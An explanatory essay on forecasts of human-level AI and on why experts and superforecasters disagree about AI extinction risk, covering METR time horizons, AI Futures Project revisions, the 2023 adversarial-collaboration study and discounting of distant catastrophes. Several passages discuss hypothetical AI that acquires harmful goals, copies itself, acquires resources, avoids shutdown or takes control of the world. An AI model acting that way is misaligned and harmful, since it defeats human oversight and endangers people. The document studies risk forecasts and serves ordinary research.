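Every date in the table is within six years, which is why this method persuades so many people that human-level AI is near. The horizons are much less certain than the table makes them look. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) noted that METR's margin of error for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. But such errors don't change the dates much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less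 than 10% in every version. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the dates by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which is one bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test for.

The same proportional increase in task length may not always bring the same increase in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this doesn't explain the rapid growth since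 then.

A bigger problem is that the tasks differ from most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, the AI doesn't work with or against anyone else, and mistakes along the way rarely do much harm. Witkin also objects that METR timed only a few people, who came from its own circles. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that an employer would not be happy with an employee who succeeded half the time, and that a graph about software cannot show that an AI could watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly.

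In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but all three are mostly about programming and mathematics. Developers can train AI on such problems by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. METR has begun to test whether AI is improving as fast on problems whose answers nobody can check quickly, which is perhaps the most important thing the curve leaves out. Its November update included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that can do 27 hours of programming but can't tell which experiment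 is worth doing is far from doing all the intellectual work people can do.

### A model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, combines several of these measurements in a mathematical model. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to the best human researchers in the world. The last before superintelligence is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is close to what most people mean by human-level AI, or somewhat beyond it.

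In outline, the model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into an AI with the efficiency of its software, so halving the computing needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the hardware. It starts from an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. In the model, AI also speeds up the research that makes software more efficient, so each advance brings the next one sooner. Once AI can do the programming, progress depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, and the superhuman researcher arrives when AI has enough of that as well. Nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so each author enters a range for each, obtains a probability distribution over dates, and adjusts it by judgement for what the model leaves out.

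The authors originally estimated the requirement for an automated coder from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, admit that this had "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. So they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They call this speed-up the uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they extend into the future is the uplift minus one:

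*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift *u*₀ of 2, a doubling time *d* of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1, the quantity that doubles, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

The weak point is the present uplift, for which estimates differ widely. METR put it between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey, the average answer was 4. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 4 brings the forecast for the automated coder forward to September 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 pushes it back to May 2029. There is good reason to distrust the survey, because in an earlier METR trial, described by Sarma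 and colleagues, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

In August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The three had built a model together, and the dates by which they gave it about a 10% chance of arriving were within six months of each other, none later than the middle of 2027. They disagreed much more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would come after October 2070.

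The group has now published enough forecasts for a rough test of how stable the method is. In April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 the most likely year for the events it describes. In December 2025 they published a new model with later dates, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate programming. The next two revisions moved the dates earlier:

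| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its estimates, newer models had kept up the fast growth, and the authors had cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also changed a judgement. He had thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year after seeing how good Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves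 the forecast about six months earlier, which is a third of the total shift. The change may have been sensible, but a reader who saw only the new date might have thought that the whole shift came from measurements.

In August the authors said they were "somewhat more confident" because they had improved their modelling and had better evidence. They were also somewhat encouraged that their three methods gave similar answers. Less than three months later, they received evidence to which the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of less than 4%.

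The evidence came from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. As a result, a more demanding milestone now had an earlier date than the automated coder had in August, as the table shows. In December 2025, Lifland and colleagues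 had decided to expect less of this same kind of early speed-up.

They also tried several simpler calculations. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat the uncertainty. Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. If they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's finding, the median is February 2027. The closeness of these dates is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company and some use the same self-reports. They say they published in a hurry and the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. They also haven't settled why their previous model was wrong, and until they do, it is hard to know how far to trust the repaired version.

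Outsiders can't check the most important number either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3. Someone who trusts METR has good reason to revise a forecast, but the new forecasts depend heavily on one organisation's interpretation of about a year of evidence from one company.

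Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took the evidence seriously but did not go as far as Lifland and colleagues. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than one possibility. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also expressed surprise at how many people were surprised, including METR's own staff. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

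### The case for later dates

The most substantial recent case for slower progress also uses data from inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with how well AI does the work that researchers give it. At OpenAI, AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for some tasks being ambiguous or impossible. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

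METR expected some gap, because the people it times are good programmers but not specialists in the particular software, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a large gap unexplained. A 41-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which would take about a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. So if AI's performance on real work lags its benchmark performance but is improving equally fast, human-level AI would arrive in, say, 2030 instead of the 2028 suggested by the benchmark.

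The case for much later dates therefore rests on Naam's other claim, that real-world performance is growing more slowly and that the gap is widening. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Growth was faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length they could handle at that modest success rate had roughly doubled or more in seven months. On METR's trend it would have nearly quadrupled. AI's ability to complete longer tasks some of the time seems to be growing faster than its reliability on them, and a company can't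 dismiss its researchers until AI is reliable.

AI's success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run but only 25% when writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research. This fits the results of METR's judgement tasks, and it suggests how progress could slow even if benchmark scores kept rising. People would still have to do the work AI is worst at, and the rest of the work would have to wait for them.

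Naam also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their view competes with the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, though it doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute. If the economists are right, the acceleration should fade when spending stops growing so fast, whereas if METR is right, it should cause further acceleration. Another year of published data from Anthropic would do a lot to settle this.

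Other people doubt that the present kind of AI can reach human level, however much computing power it gets. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argues that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. On this view, the trends can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because it depends on an invention that could come at any time. But LeCun also said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer. In late 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had criticised the hype about AI agents, said AGI was a decade away.

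Not everyone who expects human-level AI relatively late has kept the same view. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. That is one of the later dates from people who study these trends closely, but it is earlier than Erdil's 2023 median. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, conceded in May 2026 that Anthropic's coding tool was a real advance, but still saw no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy gradually, said in November that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks. Marcus and Kapoor object mainly to what others infer from the evidence, and neither offered a date of his own that new evidence could change.

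In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recounts Helen Toner's observation that the debate over timelines has shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought AGI might be 10 to 20 years away and that preparation should start because it could take a long time. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all, and thought it premature to work on controlling it. Now many of the people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, so their old reason for thinking the work premature no longer fits their forecasts.

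### How wide should a forecast be?

Ord's answer to the disagreement is that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. In March 2026 he published a distribution for transformative AI with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. To count as transformative, the AI must also be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

Ord gives two arguments against predicting a narrow range of years. First, well-informed people with different kinds of expertise disagree, so anyone who picks a narrow range has to believe that nearly everyone outside it is mistaken. Second, most of those people don't have narrow ranges themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo, whom Ord calls a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually every intellectual task. But he also gave a 10% chance that it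 would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

The first argument is weaker if some of the people who disagree have seen evidence that the others haven't. METR's investigators saw Anthropic's internal data, and a forecaster shouldn't give equal weight to someone who knows only the public models. On this view, the November evidence justifies a narrower distribution than Ord's, centred on an earlier date. However, the same episode is also a reason to keep the distribution wide. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, mainly because of one piece of evidence, so it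 could move again, in either direction, when Anthropic's next year of results arrives.

Better data won't remove all of the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same information, still reach very different conclusions. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the dispute is about how technology develops over long periods. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expects each technology to level off and the next one to take over, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Someone who doesn't believe this can look at the same curve of progress and expect it to flatten. Some forecasts only appear to conflict. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because companies can take decades to reorganise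 around a new technology, as they did when electricity came to factories.

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues grade the kinds of evidence by how robust they are. They give a high grade to the shift towards earlier dates, because surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power all show it. They give a low grade to any specific date. (Language models wrote most of the review, and the human authors had to correct invented citations.) The grades measure the evidence's consistency, not its accuracy. The methods could all have shifted in the same direction because the same few impressive products influenced them, or because forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles. Still, planners can rely on the forecasts more when asking whether human-level AI could come within ten years than when choosing between 2029 and 2034.

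Forecasts differ much less on the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon than they do in their medians. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027. Ord, whose median is 2038, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Lifland, when his median for an automated coder was still 2030, gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. None of these is a forecast of superintelligence, and the forecasters are not a random sample, because people who think human-level AI is impossible or a confused idea are unlikely to publish a forecast of when it will arrive. But most people who have estimated the date now leave a substantial chance that it is close, including many whose best guess is that it isn't. Anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 near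 zero has to reject Ord's estimate and the early part of the researchers' forecast, as well as Kokotajlo's forecast.

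## Do people who disagree about the risk really disagree about the date?

Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by 2100 may believe that superintelligence wouldn't be dangerous, or only that it won't arrive by then. Sceptics who doubt only the date have accepted most of the argument that AI is dangerous, so it would help to know how many of them there are.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chances of various disasters and had an incentive to persuade one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters,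 and neither group persuaded the other much.

The two groups disagreed less about what AI would do in the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. That five-year gap doesn't seem large enough to explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for worrying. Others thought the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. The institute therefore ran another study with fewer people and gave them much more time.

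### Eight weeks of argument

The second study ran in April and May 2023 as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

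The sceptics read material on the risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This narrow definition excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control of the world but leaves a few billion people alive and reasonably prosperous.

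| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. The team released its report in March 2024 and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

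### When AI arrives, and when it takes over

The two groups in the study hardly differed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century. Participants forecast the arrival of "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

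The two groups did disagree about what would happen next. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

Some sceptics explained the long delay by saying that AI might do 95% of mental work and still need people for the rest, much as self-driving cars had struggled with the last few unusual situations. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and thought AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world. They added that people might choose not to use the technology. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

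People who disagree about the risk also disagree a lot about time, but mostly about the period after AI overtakes people at most mental work. The study found no disagreement big enough to matter about when AGI will arrive, at least by 2100.

The groups' 405-year difference over when AI would displace humans probably doesn't explain their whole disagreement about risk. Suppose both groups thought AI equally dangerous once it had displaced humans, and that it could cause an existential catastrophe only after doing so. The concerned group put the overall risk by 2100 at 20%, so the risk given displacement must be at least 20%. The sceptics put the overall risk at 0.12%, which would then require a chance of displacement by 2100 of no more than 0.6%. The study didn't ask them for that probability, but 0.6% would be remarkably low for people who were 90% sure that AI would outperform humans in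 nearly every domain by then. It seems likelier that they also thought AI would be less dangerous once it had displaced humans.

Their comments support this, as they show several disagreements that were not about dates. Many concerned participants thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably acquire goals that led it to kill people, deliberately or as a side effect. The sceptics agreed that this was possible, but saw no strong reason to think such goals more likely than the many harmless ones an AI might have. They also doubted that even a hostile AI could easily kill everyone, and expected people to respond well to early signs of danger.

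### The next thousand years

The study's best-known result seems to point the other way. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. An outcome counted if it was any of the following:

- human extinction, whether people brought it about with AI, an AI intended it, or it happened by accident;
- a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level, caused by AI or by people using it;
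- median human well-being below 4 out of 10, caused mainly by people using AI to do great harm (a worldwide surveillance state, for example) or by AI without anyone intending it.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

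The concerned participants thought that if people got through this century, they would probably be all right, while the sceptics spread their worry over the whole millennium. The gap between the groups' estimates therefore shrinks by nearly two thirds, from 27.4 percentage points by 2100 to 10 points over a thousand years. It might even close completely, since the sceptics' medians for three separate periods add up to 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%. The two calculations can differ because medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole. With eleven people in each group, the sample is too small to be confident in either.

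80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reasonably concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next thousand years. But the long-term question not only extended the deadline by over nine hundred years, it also counted many outcomes that the original question had left out. The answers therefore don't show that the two sides agree about the danger and differ only about when it will come.

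It is possible to separate the two changes. On the original question, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. With the wider set of outcomes, but the deadline still at 2100, it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline then reduced it to 1.3 times. Measured as a ratio, then, most of the agreement appeared before anyone had added a single year. (In percentage points it is the other way round. Adding outcomes widened the gap from about 20 points to 27, and the extra time did all the narrowing.)

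The two groups were worried about different outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance to widespread misery from deliberate misuse of AI before 2100, 2.5% to widespread misery that nobody intended, and 1% to the loss of half the population. The three kinds of extinction together came to less than 0.1%. For the concerned group, extinction came to about 15%, most of it intended by an AI. The sceptics thought widespread misery more likely than the concerned group did.

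A miserable world, or one that had lost half its people, might recover, so neither is necessarily an existential catastrophe. The survey didn't ask about extinction separately for the years after 2100. If the sceptics' later worries resembled their earlier ones, very little of their 30% was about extinction. At least one sceptic did expect extinction itself to become more likely with time, saying "My view of AI x-risk [existential risk] would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. But nobody knows how many of the other ten would have agreed.

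There is also little reason to trust anyone's figures for the year 3000. Many of the participants called their own long-term forecasts very speculative. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions resolved within two years, and one study found that experts were much less accurate over 25 years. The thousand-year figures are better evidence of what people in 2023 were worried about than of what will happen.

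### If AI came quickly anyway

A more direct way to find out whether two people disagree about the date is to ask them to suppose that AI progress is fast, and see whether they still disagree. The study did something close to this. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's minds. Participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was.

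Here are the median estimates of that risk for four of the questions:

| Suppose that... | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 26% | 0.5% |
| By 2030 an AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better than itself at writing AI | 30% | 0.21% |
| By 2030 the computing power needed for a leading AI result falls a hundredfold within a month | 32% | 0.30% |
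| By 2030 METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.0% |

The first three rows describe very fast progress. In each, the sceptics' estimate at least doubles from 0.1% but remains far below the concerned group's. The row about economic growth is especially useful because the groups disagreed so much about whether such growth would happen. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. Even when both groups supposed that the growth occurred, their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of about fifty. That gap should have been much smaller if their disagreement about growth were the source of their disagreement about the risk.

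One reason is that people disagreed about what rapid growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Someone might see an economy growing at 15% as proof that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, or as proof that people had learned to control it. The second reading is more plausible because the question excluded anything produced by AI that was not under human control. That exclusion also makes the question an imperfect test, because it assumes some successful control.

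The question about METR, the AI evaluator, was the best one for bringing the sides together, and it is about what AI can do rather than how fast it improves. But the organisers calculated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or about one percentage point. In their example pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. If AI were found to have these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried while the sceptic hardly moved. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both participants thought this was more likely, so on average they expected to end up slightly closer.

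The organisers also ranked the questions by how much each group could expect to learn from the answer. The question about growth before 2070 ranked first for the concerned group. Among the questions that will be answered by 2030, the concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had raised theirs to at least 5%. So for 2030, both groups could expect to learn most from whether people they already trusted had changed their minds. The median member of either group would learn nothing about the risk from faster economic growth in the United States by 2030, though it often features in public arguments about AI.

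These effects are all small partly because of arithmetic. A person who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The organisers may also have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how people would react if several alarming things happened together. Some answers were also hasty, as participants spent about an hour each on the questions about growth and METR but only about ten minutes on the other two in the table. On another question, about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group's median fell from 37% after ten minutes' thought to 17% after an hour's.

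### What has happened since

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI achieved.

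If the sceptics' low estimates of risk depended on slow progress, these results should have raised them. The sceptics' answers in 2023 suggest that the increase would be small, but they could be just as wrong about their own reactions as some concerned participants were. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, and then several of them lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention. The sceptics' figures also all date from the spring of 2023, long before the fast progress and early forecasts of 2026, so repeating the study today might give quite different results.

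The experts' dates were wrong too, though by less. Rosenberg and colleagues regard it as an open question how far success with short-term forecasts carries over to forecasts for 2100, so the experts' smaller error may not make their extinction forecasts more trustworthy. Someone can be good at predicting when an AI will win a maths medal without having any special insight into whether it will try to kill people.

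### Arguments on a podcast

A study of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, can't show how common each reason for doubt is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) approached the problem by analysing public interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. They first posted their results in December 2025 and revised them in September 2026.

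Several language models worked together to break each guest's argument into its premises, including some the guest left unstated. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

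The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When two conclusions conflicted, about 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, about 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Forecasts made up about 11% of the premises in these arguments, so their share of the root disagreements was more than twice their share of the premises.

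Some forecasts are about things other than dates, however. The study's main example compares Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. One of their root disagreements is about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. That depends on the speed of change, and would matter just as much if the change began in 2100. Another is whether people could recover from a serious failure with the help of many well-behaved AI systems.

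Some optimists did base their view on timing. The researchers grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism and found ten, each from a different speaker, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Most conclusions had only one line of argument behind them, so these ten account for roughly one in nine of the optimistic conclusions. In six other arguments, speakers claimed that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because people design it and it doesn't evolve. An optimist who relies on that argument would have no reason to change position if superintelligence arrived next year.

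The one-in-nine figure is only a rough guide to what sceptics in general believe, because the podcast guests were not a random sample and one host chose them all. The method also captures only the reasons people give aloud. A guest who is sure that superintelligence is a century away may spend the interview explaining why the machines would be friendly and never mention the date.

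## Does a catastrophe matter less if it is far off?

The median sceptic in the 2023 study expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future only in 2450. Someone could accept that date, and accept that AI might then kill everyone, and still think that people today have more pressing things to worry about. Economists make a similar judgement whenever they compare a cost now with a benefit later. They multiply the later amount by a discount factor, which for a yearly rate *r* and a delay of *t* years is

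1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At the 3.5% a year that British officials normally use, a benefit of £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today.

Whether it makes sense to discount human extinction depends on why a later benefit should count for less. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the official British guidance, adds together rates for three unrelated reasons: people will be richer (2%), something may go badly wrong first (1%), and people would rather have good things sooner (0.5%).

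The Treasury expects the average person's consumption to grow by 2% a year. At that rate people will be about twice as rich in 35 years, and an extra pound will do them about half as much good. This is a reason to discount future money but not future lives, since being rich doesn't make a death any less bad. When a project affects health or life, the Treasury therefore leaves growing wealth out of the discount rate, which then starts at 1.5% a year. A death in 50 years counts about half as much as a death now.

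Extinction from AI in 2070 does matter less today if something else, such as a pandemic, might kill everyone first. But this justifies a discount only as large as the yearly chance of such an event, and the Treasury's 1% also covers lesser disruptions that people would survive. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would give humanity little more than a one-in-three chance of lasting another century. Nicholas Stern, who led a British review of the economics of climate change in 2006, put the figure at 0.1%, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* At that rate, an event 50 years away counts only about 5% less than one today.

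The allowance for catastrophe also has to leave out the risk from AI. In a policy paper, the UK government explains that a high allowance implies consuming more in the near term, because of the shocks to come. That makes sense if nobody can prevent the shocks. If officials reasoned this way about a preventable disaster, the more likely AI was to kill everyone, the less they would spend on stopping it.

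So only pure time preference, the bare preference for sooner over later, could make a distant extinction matter much less.

### Eight billion deaths, in 50 years or in 500

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill 8 billion people. That is 800 million expected deaths. The table shows the discount factor at two rates and the discounted number of expected deaths.

| When it would happen | At 1% a year | At 5% a year |
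|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | 0.61 (486 million deaths) | 0.09 (70 million deaths) |
| In 500 years | 0.007 (5.5 million deaths) | 0.00000000003 (one fiftieth of a death) |

Even the 70 million is more than the number of people who now die in a year. A government that discounted deaths at 5%, far above the Treasury's rate, would still have to treat a 10% chance of extinction in 50 years as one of the worst problems it faced. The danger would become negligible only if that high rate were combined with a delay of centuries.

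If 1% and 5% seem equally likely to be the right discount rate, it makes sense to average the two discount factors rather than use a rate midway between them. Over 500 years the average factor is about 0.0035, which is what a single rate of 1.1% would give. That is close to the lower rate because the higher one contributes almost nothing to the average. The Treasury lowers its rates after 30 years and again after 75 because it is uncertain about the numbers that go into them.

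In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) go further. They recommend a special low discount rate for projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as preparing for a pandemic, because these projects do the most good when people are worst off. The rate would be 1.5% for the first 30 years and 1% for the next 45. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to belong in the same group. At these rates, a disaster in 50 years would count about 52% as much as the same disaster today. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend that officials use no discount rate and instead work out the effects on people's welfare explicitly.

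### Is a later death less bad?

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit thought that figures like those in the bottom right of the table refute pure time preference. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that the usual defences of discounting confuse time with other things that tend to go with it. For instance, predictions about the distant future are less reliable, but then people should discount them for being unreliable, not for being about the distant future. If engineers bury nuclear waste that is certain to leak and kill people in 500 years, unreliability gives no reason to count those deaths for less. People also tend to know less about distant places, but nobody proposes counting a death for 1% less with every kilometre.

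Most moral philosophers agree with Parfit, even those who disagree on most other things. Mogensen points out that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. Economists are more divided. William Nordhaus, for example, used a 1.5% rate of pure time preference in his work on climate change.

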